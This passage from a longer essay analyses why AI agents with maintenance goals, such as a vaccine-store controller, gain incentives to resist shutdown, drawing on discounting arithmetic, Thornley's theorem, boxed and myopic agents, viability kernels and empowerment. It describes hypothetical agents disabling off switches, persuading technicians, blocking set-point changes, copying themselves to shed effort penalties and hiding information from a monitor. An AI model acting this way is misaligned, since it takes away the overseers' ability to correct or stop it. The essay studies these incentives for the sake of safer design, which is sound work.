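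An agent's effective horizon depends on both the discount factor and the length of the time step. If the agent acts once a minute, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 minutes, and the weight on a penalty an hour away is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. With penalties scaled to one sixtieth of a point per minute, avoiding a permanent shutdown is worth 1.65 points, compared with 99 for hourly steps. To keep the hourly agent's horizon of 100 hours, the designer would need a γ of about 0.99983 per minute. Failing to adjust γ is more dangerous when the steps get longer. With daily steps, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 days, and avoiding shutdown is worth 2,376 points.

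Some agents don't have steps of a fixed length. The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes in *The Shutdown Problem* that each action starts a new step, so the agent's own actions set the step length. If an upgrade lets such an agent act twice as often and nobody changes γ, its horizon measured in hours is halved. Discounting by elapsed clock time rather than by step avoids this.

### An average over all time

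Scoring the agent by its average points per hour over an endless future removes the need to choose a horizon, which is tempting for a job with no end. The agent then scores −0.01 if it keeps running and −1 if it is off.

A one-off loss does not change an average taken over endless hours. An agent with this objective would therefore give up 1,000 points, or a million, to prevent a permanent shutdown. It would also let the store get too warm for a year, losing 8,760 points, if the year's work raised the share of hours in range from 99% to 99.01% forever. The gain must be permanent, because a safeguard that is sure to fail one day does not change the average.

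The average gives the agent no reason to prevent a 30-day repair if it is certain that someone will turn it back on. If it sees even a 1% chance that nobody will, it again has reason to accept any finite loss to prevent the repair. An average is therefore a poor choice wherever staff might switch the agent off for maintenance and the agent can't be sure they intend to turn it back on.

Using an average can also make the agent useless. Starting to cool the store tomorrow gives the same average as starting today, and the same is true every day, so the agent can put it off forever. A designer who uses an average needs another rule that counts the early losses.

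### A lower price, but not zero

Discounting limits how many points an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. It doesn't change the sign of the difference in value between staying on and being shut down, so the agent still has a reason to resist in any way that loses it no points. Even at γ = 0.9, avoiding a shutdown 100 hours away is worth 0.0003 points. If the agent can disable the remote switch without losing points and has nothing better to do with that hour, it will do so.

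Designers can penalize an agent for resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent faces the 5-point tampering penalty from the earlier example and a 10% chance of immediate, permanent shutdown. Disabling the switch then gains it 0.99, 9.9 or 99 points at the three discount factors, before the penalty is subtracted. The penalty outweighs the gain only at γ = 0.9. If the shutdown is certain, the gain exceeds the penalty even at γ = 0.9, where it is 9.9 points.

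Lowering γ further would also discourage useful work. Suppose that servicing the compressor takes the store out of range for two hours, which loses about 2 points, and then raises the in-range share from 99% to 99.5%. The improvement gains 0.005 points an hour, worth about 0.05, 0.5 or 5 points in total at the three discount factors. Only the agent with γ = 0.999 would service the compressor, but that agent would also give up as many as 990 points to stay on. The same factor, 1/(1 − γ), multiplies the value of the improvement and the value of staying on.

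### Thornley's Third Theorem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proved a general version of this trade-off that doesn't rely on a discount factor. His Third Theorem addresses the hope that an agent with a job to do might prefer doing it to spending time and energy interfering with an off switch.

Thornley writes each trajectory as a list of utilities, which measure how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the agent gets 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, and then someone presses the shutdown button. The theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utilities and the same time of shutdown, and that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z) and complete.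 Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, and if it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer that option.

The remaining condition is patience. Take a trajectory ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, *j*, **c**⟩, where *i* is the utility at some earlier step, *j* is the utility at a later one, and the bold letters stand for whatever comes before, between and after them. An agent is minimally patient if there is at least one such trajectory, and some positive amount *e*, for which both of these hold:

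- It prefers ⟨**a**, *i* − *e*, **b**, *j* + *ke*, **c**⟩ to the original. It would give up *e* early to gain *ke* later.
- It prefers the original to ⟨**a**, *i* + *e*, **b**, *j* − *le*, **c**⟩. It would turn down an extra *e* early if this cost it *le* later.

The numbers *k* and *l* are the agent's exchange rates between early and late utility, and a more patient agent accepts lower rates. For an agent with a discount factor γ, each must be greater than 1/γ^*n*, where *n* is the number of steps between the two moments. Over 100 one-hour steps, this threshold is about 1.1 at γ = 0.999, 2.7 at γ = 0.99 and 38,000 at γ = 0.9. Even an agent with γ = 0.9 is minimally patient if the later gain can be large enough, and only γ = 0 rules out minimal patience completely.

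The proof compares the original trajectory with ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, shutdown⟩. The two are identical up to the step worth *j*, which the second replaces with someone pressing the shutdown button. By completeness, the agent either prefers the original trajectory, prefers the one ending in shutdown, or is indifferent between them.

The agent prefers ⟨**a**, *i* − *e*, **b**, *j* + *ke*, **c**⟩ to the original trajectory. If it also prefers the original to shutdown, then by transitivity it prefers ⟨**a**, *i* − *e*, **b**, *j* + *ke*, **c**⟩ to shutdown. It would therefore accept a loss of *e* at the earlier step to avoid being shut down at the later one.

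If the agent prefers shutdown to the original trajectory, then by transitivity it also prefers shutdown to ⟨**a**, *i* + *e*, **b**, *j* − *le*, **c**⟩, because it prefers the original to that trajectory. It would therefore pass up an extra *e* early on to be shut down later.

If it is indifferent between the original and shutdown, transitivity gives both results.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which seems a modest requirement for a useful agent and holds for any discount factor γ above about 0.495. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that a step with no discoveries just before shutdown makes no difference to it, so ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It must then prefer ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩, so it would give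 up all 50 facts at the first step to delay shutdown by one step.

A more patient agent will also give up more in advance to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, because its lower *k* means a larger *e* if the later gain *ke* stays fixed. Thornley's result has no threshold for γ, whereas a theorem by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, establishes a reason to avoid shutdown only when γ is close enough to 1.

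For a maintenance objective, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent would give something up to prevent shutdown or to cause it. That depends on the scoring rule. The agent would act to prevent shutdown in version (a) of the vaccine store and to cause it in version (b), where penalties stop at shutdown.

Thornley also assumes that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utilities up to shutdown. This is false for an agent that still loses points after shutdown if a backup cools the vials in one trajectory and nothing does in the other. The designer has to fix what happens to the store after shutdown before the lists can stand for whole trajectories. The proof then works as before.

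The theorem is about what an agent would be willing to give up, but doesn't establish that the agent will ever have the chance to make such a trade. So Thornley says that the result "suggests" the agent would be willing to spend resources on the button. The practical argument also assumes that a useful agent has to be patient in many situations and at fairly low exchange rates. This seems right for most jobs, and the compressor service is one example.

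Thornley considers training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward and calls the idea promising. However, a more patient agent is more useful but will also give up more to manipulate the button. The approach therefore depends on whether people can make manipulation require a larger sacrifice than the agent will accept. In the vaccine store, emailing the technician requires almost no sacrifice, so the designer would have to make interference harder or impossible as well as lowering γ.

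### Set points that people can change

Some advocates of set-point goals argue that agents with such goals are naturally easy to interrupt, because people can change a set point at any time. If the agent may have a different target next week, it has little reason to plan for that week or to make sure it is still running then.

The arithmetic partly supports this argument. A discount factor of 0.999 has the same effect on plans as a 0.1% chance each hour that scoring ends. If there is also a 1% chance each hour that someone changes the set point, and nothing after the change counts, the combined factor is 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989. The effective horizon falls from 1,000 hours to 91, and avoiding a permanent shutdown is worth 90 points instead of 990.

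That is a large reduction, although 90 points is still a strong reason to stay on. The reduction is this large only if the set point changes often. A 1% hourly chance means a new set point about every four days, which would be odd for vaccines. With one change a year on average, the horizon falls only to about 898 hours.

More importantly, the result depends on how the agent scores the hours after a change. In the next table, γ = 0.999 and each hour there is a 1% chance that the band changes to one that doesn't overlap the old one. After a change, a running agent keeps the store in the new band for 99% of hours. The last column shows how much a running agent would gain if it could prevent all changes.

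| Scoring after a change | Value of staying on | Value of blocking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing counts; −1 per out-of-range hour before it | 90 | −9 |
| Nothing counts; +1 per in-range hour before it | 90 | 900 |
| By the old set point | 90 | 900 |
| By the new set point | 990 | 0 |

Suppose the agent keeps scoring the store by the old set point. After the change, it will hold the vials at a temperature that its present objective counts as wrong, and lose a point almost every hour. If it can block changes, by locking the settings page or persuading staff to leave the number alone, it gains about 900 points. With no more changes to expect, staying on is worth 990 points again. The agent therefore has a reason to control the uncertainty that was supposed to make it easy to interrupt.

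If the agent scores itself by whatever set point is current, it has no reason to block changes to the set point. But it also has no reason to stop planning at the next change, because staying on will be just as useful for meeting the new set point, so its horizon is still 1,000 hours. This scoring rule is probably what most people want from an adjustable thermostat, but it does nothing to stop a planning agent from resisting shutdown.

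The argument therefore holds only if the agent gives the old set point no weight after a change and has no influence over when changes happen. The first two rows show that the first condition alone is not enough. When the agent earns points for in-range hours, a change stops it earning them, so it has a 900-point incentive to prevent changes. When it only loses points, a change stops the losses, so it has a small incentive to cause one. As with shutdown, the constant in the reward determines which incentive the agent has.

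### Short mandates that someone has to renew

A designer can also split a standing job into short ones. Suppose the agent has a mandate to run the store until midnight, is scored only on the hours before then, and stops at midnight unless a nurse renews the mandate. Avoiding shutdown is worth 23.76 points when the mandate starts and 0.99 in the last hour. With one-hour mandates, it is never worth more than 0.99. If the score instead covered a rolling 24-hour window, avoiding shutdown would always be worth 23.76 points.

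This works only if scoring stops when the mandate ends. If the agent instead earns a point for each in-range hour and keeps earning after renewal, another day is worth 23.76 points to it, so it has a reason to get the nurse to renew. Because staff could stop the agent at each daily renewal, it would have a reason to influence them every day.

A one-day horizon also makes the agent somewhat less useful. An agent that counts only today's results won't order a spare part that takes three days to arrive, or spend two hours on maintenance whose benefits come over months. It also has no reason to leave accurate notes for tomorrow's agent. Staff have to do this planning themselves or reward it separately, and they need a backup in case nobody renews the mandate one night.

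Researchers call a bounded run of this kind an episode. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses episodes to design an agent with no reason to seek power over the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step scores 0. Each episode also has a time limit. The agent picks its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only.

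The safety argument depends on both the deadline and the walls. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then the agent has already received all the rewards that count. Any power it gained outside would come too late to increase those rewards.

The agent still has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the time limit, because its rewards are never negative and are zero once the door opens. Cohen and colleagues also considered blackmail, in which the agent threatens damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They did not think this was extremely dangerous, because the agent would need the operator to carry out the threat, and the operator could leave and not do it.

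The vaccine agent can't have such walls, because its job is to act on the world outside its computer. An email it sends at 9 am can prevent a shutdown at noon, well before the agent's mandate ends. A daily deadline limits the benefit of outside influence but doesn't eliminate it. The boxed design would better suit an advisory program, such as one that writes next week's maintenance schedule for staff to check and carry out.

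### How later episodes can start to matter again

Even in the sealed room, the agent might come to care about what happens after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that, as the agent learns how its rewards work, two explanations can fit its experience equally well. The reward might be the number the operator gives or the number stored in the computer's memory. If the agent believes it is the number in memory, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory.

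Their answer was to make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assumed that a model that also tracks outside events would need more memory. From this they proved that a strong enough penalty on memory makes it as likely as desired that the agent eventually settles permanently on models that give it no reason to influence those events. The proof doesn't establish how the agent behaves before then, and the algorithm needs far more computation than any real computer can provide.

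An ordinary mandate can have a simpler version of this fault. If staff calculate Monday's score on Tuesday morning from the temperature log, the agent can raise its score by arranging for someone to alter the log overnight. It then has a reason to influence events after midnight, even though only Monday counts under the specification. Copying each reading to a record that nobody can change would remove that opportunity.

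Training code can also extend the horizon by accident. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes episodes that reach a true final state from those that a time limit cuts off partway. Many learning algorithms count the future as worth 0 after a true final state, but after a cut-off they may add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. If a designer sets a 24-hour limit and the code treats it as a cut-off, the agent learns to value what happens after those 24 hours.

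The same thesis describes episodes as independent, so that what happens in one doesn't affect how the environment behaves in the next. This assumption fails in a vaccine store, where a compressor that the agent overworks on Monday is still worn on Tuesday. If engineers train the agent in one store, day after day, and keep the versions with the best monthly record, they select for habits that make later days easier. They could also favour versions that are good at getting their mandates renewed, even though no daily score rewarded this.

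### Training an agent to look one step ahead

The shortest possible horizon is a single step, which corresponds to γ = 0. An agent trained this way is called myopic. A strictly myopic agent would be very bad at running a refrigerator. If turning on the compressor now cools the refrigerator only in the next step, the agent has no reason to turn it on. Thornley expects that agents without even minimal patience would appear to be "flailing wildly".

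Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed in *MONA* that an overseer supply the foresight. Their method trains the agent only on the immediate reward for each action, but that reward includes the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. For example, an engineer might approve of running the compressor now because the afternoon will be hot. The agent learns to run it for the approval, and what happens in the afternoon doesn't affect its training.

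Farquhar and colleagues proved that under this method, the agent has an incentive to control its present state and reward but not later ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to control all of them. Under this method, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

One of their experiments comes close to shutdown resistance. An agent on a small grid can push two boxes toward a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, and the designers want it to deliver one box and finish. An agent with a long enough horizon blocks the camera with a box, so that nothing ends the episode, and then delivers both. The point for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, far more than it needs. An agent that looks only one step ahead,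 and receives accurate approval for each step, delivers one box and leaves the camera alone.

When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. At each noise level they described, some horizon was still long enough for good work but too short for the agent to block the camera. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a toy grid where the experimenters could test every horizon. A designer with a real store would have to find the safe range without knowing every way the agent could interfere.

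Approval must also not depend on what happens afterwards. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the right answers in the training data, and with ordinary training the model learned to hide it in the wording. One-step training prevented this. But when the experimenters based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the model hid nationality in the wording again. If the engineer's approval in the vaccine store came from tomorrow's temperature log, the agent would again earn more today for actions that made tomorrow go well, and being off tomorrow would make it go badly.

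The method gives up strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. An agent trained on approval would probably never learn such a move. In early 2025, they didn't recommend the method for existing systems, because the danger from them was still limited, and advised developers to increase monitoring first. They also warned that the method removes only the incentives that reinforcement learning creates. A language model might have picked up longer-term aims elsewhere in its training.

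A short horizon reduces an agent's usefulness more in some jobs than in others. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They became more reliable as the researchers trained them on longer stretches of work, but the improvement levelled off at an intermediate length. This result is about the length of the training material rather than the horizon of an objective, so it is only weak evidence that the longest horizons may add little. For the vaccine store, the designer can check this directly by listing the tasks whose benefits must arrive within the horizon. If the longest task is ordering a spare part that takes three days to arrive, a horizon of 1,000 hours gives the agent far more reason to stay on than the work requires.

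## Working out which disturbances the agent has reason to control

An agent with a horizon of 1,000 hours doesn't have a reason to control everything that happens in that time. Rain on the roof of the vaccine store barely changes the temperature inside, while a power cut can ruin the vials by evening. A designer can work out in advance which disturbances will matter to the agent by listing them, estimating how often each would push the store out of range and what each way of dealing with it would require, and checking which option gives the agent the highest score. The store's figures are again illustrative.

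### Ways to deal with a disturbance

*Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, describes the standard methods of countering disturbances. With feedback, a controller corrects an error after it appears, as the vaccine agent does when it starts the compressor at 6 °C. A buffer, such as insulation, absorbs the disturbance without any action. With feedforward, the controller acts on a warning, for example by cooling the store before a hot afternoon.

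Feedback always lets some error through, so it suits variables that drift slowly. Insulation slows warming whatever its cause, but it can't keep a cold store colder than its surroundings forever. Feedforward relies on forecasts, and its errors accumulate unless feedback corrects them.

An agent that can act on the wider world can also remove the source of a disturbance. The planner in the house did this when it responded to a warning by emailing the electrician instead of adjusting the heating.

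Shutdown is a difficult disturbance to control because an agent that is off has no feedback and can't correct the disturbance. The agent has to prepare in advance, either with a buffer that works while the agent is off, such as a backup compressor, or by making the shutdown less likely.

### Estimating the hazard rate

Suppose the vials spoil as soon as the store leaves its band, and nobody restocks it. The agent scores one point for each hour in which the vials are usable, whether it is on or off. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per hour that the store leaves its band for good. The chance of lasting *n* hours is then (1 − λ)^*n*, and the expected discounted number of hours in range is

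1 + γ(1 − λ) + γ²(1 − λ)² + … = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − λ)).

| Hazard rate per hour | Chance of lasting a day | Chance of lasting a year | Discounted hours, γ = 0.9 | Discounted hours, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97.6% | 0.02% | 9.91 | 909 |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 42% | 9.99 | 5,000 |

The same safety improvement is worth about five minutes of cold storage to one agent and 4,091 hours to the other. When γ is close to 1, the formula is roughly 1/((1 − γ) + λ), which adds the hazard rate, λ, to the agent's impatience, 1 − γ. A hazard rate equal to 1 − γ halves the score, and one a hundredth as large lowers it by about 1%. The designer can therefore ignore any disturbance that is very unlikely to occur within the effective horizon, unless the agent can prevent it without giving anything up.

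However, protection is never complete, so further cuts in the hazard rate λ always raise the score. At γ = 0.9999, successive tenfold cuts raise it from 5,000 to 9,091 and then to 9,901, with the gains shrinking as it approaches its limit of 10,000. Without discounting, the expected time in range is about 1/λ, so every tenfold cut multiplies it by ten.

Hazard rates for rare events are hard to estimate. If a store has run for 1,000 hours without a power cut, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003 per hour, since a store with that rate has a 5% chance of going that long without one. An agent that assumes the highest rate consistent with a short record will add far more protection than the store needs.

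### Pricing the options

Suppose the total hazard rate of 0.001 comes from long power cuts (0.0006), compressor failures (0.0003) and a technician who switches the agent off with no backup in place (0.0001). The agent can spend 20 points on a battery, which lowers the hazard rate of long power cuts to 0.0001. It can also spend 300 points on a separate power line that never fails. The table gives the agent's score after subtracting the points it spends.

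| γ per hour | Do nothing | Battery | Separate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 75 | −204 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 647 | 414 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 1,647 | 1,700 |

If the target temperature, power supply and prices stay the same, lengthening the horizon changes the agent's best option from tolerating the power cuts to absorbing them, and then to removing their source. An engineer who tested the agent at γ = 0.99 would see it leave the power supply alone, and might wrongly conclude that agents with set points have no reason to control infrastructure.

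The calculation adds the hazard rates, which is accurate only when they are small and independent. They are not independent if, for example, a storm could both cut the power and keep the technician from reaching a broken compressor. The designer should then treat the storm as a single disturbance when evaluating protection against it.

### Having enough responses

There is also a limit on what any controller can achieve, however well it chooses. Ashby, who built the Homeostat, set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

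V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V is variety, E the outcomes for the variable, D the disturbances, R the controller's responses and K the variety that buffers absorb. Variety is easiest to count in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities.

Suppose eight disturbances can affect the vaccine store and each needs a different response, but the agent has only four responses. The disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the responses have 2. Without a buffer, at least 1 bit of variety remains in the outcome, so the store can end up in at least two conditions and the agent can't always get the one it wants. The designer can fix this by adding four responses, adding a buffer that absorbs 1 bit, or halving the number of disturbances.

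Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the common version of the law that leaves out K and always requires a controller to have at least as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium looking for food can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment. Satisfying the full law doesn't guarantee success either, since a controller with plenty of responses can still pick the wrong one.

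The way a designer applies the law can make an agent better able to resist shutdown. Principia Cybernetica Web recommends giving a system as much internal variety as possible, because the variety of disturbances has no limit. If an engineer follows this advice by giving the vaccine agent email, a purchasing account and control of the door locks, the agent can deal with more disturbances, but it can also influence the technician. Insulation reduces the variety of outcomes without giving the agent any new way to act on people.

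Ashby also showed that how much a controller can regulate depends on how much information can reach it. If the vaccine agent can't see the maintenance calendar, it can't time a response to the technician's visit. It also can't warn the nurse to move the vials, so hiding the calendar removes a useful response along with a dangerous one.

### States from which the store can still stay in range

A store's temperature can be at its set point even when the vials inside are going to spoil. Suppose the power fails, the store warms by 1 °C an hour without cooling, and a generator can hold the temperature steady until its fuel runs out. At *T* °C with *f* hours of fuel, the store will stay within its upper limit of 8 °C for (8 − *T*) + *f* hours. At the set point of 5 °C with four hours of fuel, it will last seven hours, so the vials will spoil if the power is off for twelve.

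Control theorists call the set of states from which the system can stay in range its viability kernel. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines it for a finite time τ. In simplified notation, it is

Viab(τ) = {*x*₀ : some choice of actions keeps *x*(*t*) in range for every *t* from 0 to τ},

where *x*₀ is the starting state and *x*(*t*) the state at time *t*.

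The kernel can only shrink as the required time grows. Any plan that keeps the store in range for 12 hours also does so for the first six, so every state in the 12-hour kernel is also in the 6-hour kernel. The reverse is not always true. At 5 °C, the store needs three hours of fuel to be in the 6-hour kernel and nine to be in the 12-hour kernel. If the tank holds ten hours of fuel, only a store at 2 °C with a full tank can last 16 hours, and no state lasts 17.

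A program can find the kernel for unlimited time by starting with all the states in range. In the method described in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), it removes every action that leads outside the current set, then every state with no action left, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009), which applies the idea to managing natural resources, the kernels for longer and longer times also form a decreasing sequence. If the sequence stops changing, the remaining set is the kernel for unlimited time.

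That set may be empty, as it is for the store with no mains power. *The method of characteristics revisited* proves that, when the set is empty and suitable mathematical conditions hold, there is a maximum time that any starting state can last. It calls the states that last longest the "viability core". For the store, the core is the single state of 2 °C and a full tank.

An agent that has to keep a store's refrigerator in range for 12 hours can do it by keeping the fuel tank topped up. If it has to do so indefinitely, what's inside the store won't be enough, and it will need fuel deliveries or a repair crew. It then has a reason to influence the people who provide them.

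Uncertainty shrinks the set further. In *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017), a state belongs to the robust kernel only if a single strategy keeps the system in range in every scenario on a given list, so adding a scenario can never enlarge the kernel. "Keep the store in range whatever happens" is therefore a dangerous specification. If the list includes a month-long shutdown with no backup, a strategy can meet this specification only by preventing the shutdown. An agent that weighs scenarios by probability would treat the same shutdown as one hazard among many, and might do nothing about it.

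### When a capped goal still rewards more effort

The broomstick flooded the workshop because it was never quite certain that the cauldron was full. Arbital traces this to Cromwell's rule, the principle that a reasoner should never give a factual claim a probability of exactly 1. In the Disney film, the broomstick also repairs itself when Mickey tries to destroy it, and builds helpers that keep pouring.

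Suppose the broomstick starts with a 1% doubt that the cauldron is full, and each extra bucket halves that doubt. The first bucket raises the probability of success by half a percentage point, and the tenth raises it by about a thousandth of a percentage point. If a full cauldron adds 1 to the broomstick's score and each extra bucket subtracts 0.001, the broomstick pours three extra buckets and stops, because the fourth would add only about 0.0006 to its expected score before the subtraction. If pouring subtracts nothing, it never stops, because each bucket still raises the probability slightly.

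The vaccine agent has the same kind of doubt about the present, because its thermometer may be wrong, so it can always gain a little from another thermometer. Unlike the broomstick after 1 pm, it also has doubts about every future hour. A maintenance objective therefore gives an agent more to make sure of than a one-off task does.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered two ways of making a paperclip agent settle for "good enough". One agent has to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. Even with this wide target, it keeps counting, just as the agent with 32 paperclips kept checking. The other agent accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success, but that plan might be the one that maximises the probability of success by taking over everything in reach.

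Arbital describes thresholds of this kind more favorably, but adds that the rest of the agent has to follow the same rule. If some part of the program tries to maximize its memory efficiency, the agent as a whole still has an open-ended goal. The threshold also doesn't rule out the broomstick destroying the world after 1 pm.

### Making effort costly

Another remedy is to penalize effort. For example, an agent might have the sole goal of having exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and lose a little score for every thought and action. It won't build a fortress around the bin to make theft slightly less likely, because the work would lose more score than the added security would gain.

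Critics of this remedy point out that the agent could rent a server, copy its own code, delete the part that penalizes effort, and run the copy. The copy would then work without limit to protect the bin, and the original agent would get nearly all the benefit with a few minutes' effort. Giving the original other goals might not help either, because it could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

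Defenders of set-point goals reply that a copy uses resources and that its creator remains responsible for what it does. They also say that a well-designed agent has many objectives, so if a fortress would damage any of the others, that is a reason not to build it. Each extra layer of wall also adds less protection for the bin than the one before, so the agent should turn to something else. Finally, someone who orders 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away, not keep exactly 100 in a bin forever.

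The critics are right about an agent that counts only its own effort. Suppose building the copy takes 1 point of effort, building the fortress takes 500, and the fortress brings a gain of 20. The original won't build the fortress itself, but it gains a net 19 points if the copy does. If the objective counts effort by any program, the same plan loses 481 points, so the agent has no reason to follow it.

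The reply about multiple objectives works only to the extent that the fortress harms something the agent counts. A vaccine agent that also counts money and staff access would lose points for walling off the store, but it might lose none if a copy sent the technician persuasive emails all day. Responsibility likewise restrains the agent only if its objective penalizes what the copy does. The point about taking the paperclips away makes sense for a delivery but doesn't apply to vaccines, which are supposed to stay cold.

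Penalizing effort reduces overprotection, but a designer should penalize spending, computing time and interference with people, no matter who or what does the work. This is harder than penalizing only the agent's own actions, because someone has to trace what its copies do.

### Wide control as insurance

No list of disturbances is complete, and an agent might prepare for the missing ones by increasing its control in general. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that long-run homeostasis favours this strategy. They start from an agent that is part of its environment, can suffer damage, and drifts toward a terminal state, where its actions have no effect, unless it acts to prevent this. Controlling everything that affects its survival, including dangers it hasn't met yet, helps the agent avoid terminal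 states for as long as possible in an open-ended world.

They measure this control by empowerment, which is how strongly an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes it as

𝓔 = max *I*(*A*; *O*),

where *A* is a sequence of actions, *O* is a later observation, and *I* is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. An agent with four buttons, each with its own reliable effect, has an empowerment of 2 bits. If two of the buttons do the same thing, it has about 1.6 bits, and if every button has the same effect it has none. (The power that Turner and colleagues define in their theorems is different, because it averages over possible goals.)

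An agent has no empowerment once it is permanently off, so one that maximises empowerment over a long horizon has a direct reason to avoid shutdown. It also has a direct reason to avoid situations that merely narrow its options, such as losing its email account.

The inference from homeostasis to empowerment is weaker. An agent that can set the store to any temperature from −20 to 40 °C has more empowerment than one that can only reach 2 to 8 °C, but the extra settings add nothing to its score. Wide control helps a maintenance agent only as protection against disturbances it can't foresee, and that protection takes resources. If the store is well insulated and the list of disturbances is nearly complete, the agent has little to gain from wider control.

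Kiefer's comparison with active inference supports this doubt. Active inference is a theory of how organisms act. In it, an agent has preferred observations, which can represent its set points, and "risk" measures how far a plan's results would depart from them. Kiefer cites earlier work in which empowerment is the special case where every plan is equally risky. A maintenance agent's plans usually differ in risk, so it would often give up some breadth of control to keep the temperature right.

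Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect such agents to care for others. Other agents can expand or limit what an agent can do in a shared world, so protecting their ability to act may protect its own. But this gives an agent a reason to help people only while they are useful or predictable. In one experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite, agents that could see a partner's condition looked after the partner only when their own drive included the partner's deviation from its set points. The researchers had to put concern for the partner into the objective, which suggests designers can't count on it appearing by itself.

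Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be more willing to accept correction because it shares people's priorities. Their paper outlines how to study this in simulations but doesn't test it. For a vaccine store, a simpler option is to give the agent no drive for its own survival and score it only on the state of the vials.

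### Agents trained to avoid surprise

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers trained small agents to keep their surroundings stable without giving them any other task. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewarded an agent for reaching states like those it had already seen in the same episode. A statistical model estimates the probability of each state from the agent's history, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. A state with a 50% probability earns about −0.7, and one with a 1% probability earns about −4.6. The model updates after every step, so the agent in effect creates its own set point.

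The experiments used environments in which disruption arrives unless the agent acts. In Tetris, where blocks keep falling, the trained agent cleared rows and stopped losing, and it did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In the video game Doom, the agent dodged fireballs. A simulated humanoid braced itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents trained to seek novelty got worse at Tetris and Doom as training went on, and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

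In one maze in the study, enemies chased the agent, which could reach a safe room only through doors that moved between episodes. The agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. It discovered this strategy only when given an extra reward for exploring.

Agents that avoid surprise can also hide from disturbances. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a world with an empty room and a room of moving particles. The agent saw only a small area around itself and could stop nearby particles. An agent trained on Berseth and colleagues' method often stayed in the empty room, because particles it couldn't see didn't surprise it.

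Rhinehart and colleagues' own agent, IC2, kept a model of the whole world, including objects out of view, and was rewarded for keeping its beliefs about that world from changing. It looked for the particles and stopped them. In a 3D room it froze a bouncing box, and in Doom it turned around to find monsters and shot them. An agent rewarded only for gaining information found the moving objects and watched them without interfering.

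These comparisons suggest checking what a maintenance objective scores. If it scores only the agent's sensor reading, the agent can do well by preventing the sensor from detecting disturbances. If it scores how certain the agent is, a predictable change doesn't lower the score, and that might include a scheduled shutdown. If it scores whether the world stays the same, even a predictable shutdown lowers the score. An objective based on the actual temperature of the vials is closest to the last of these, though it covers only one variable.

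Rhinehart and colleagues warned that several robots trained this way in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, since a disabled robot is easier to predict. An agent near living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. None of the experiments included people or an off switch. The experiments show that a reward for stability alone can teach a small agent to immobilise moving things, but they are weaker evidence about a modern agent that follows written instructions.

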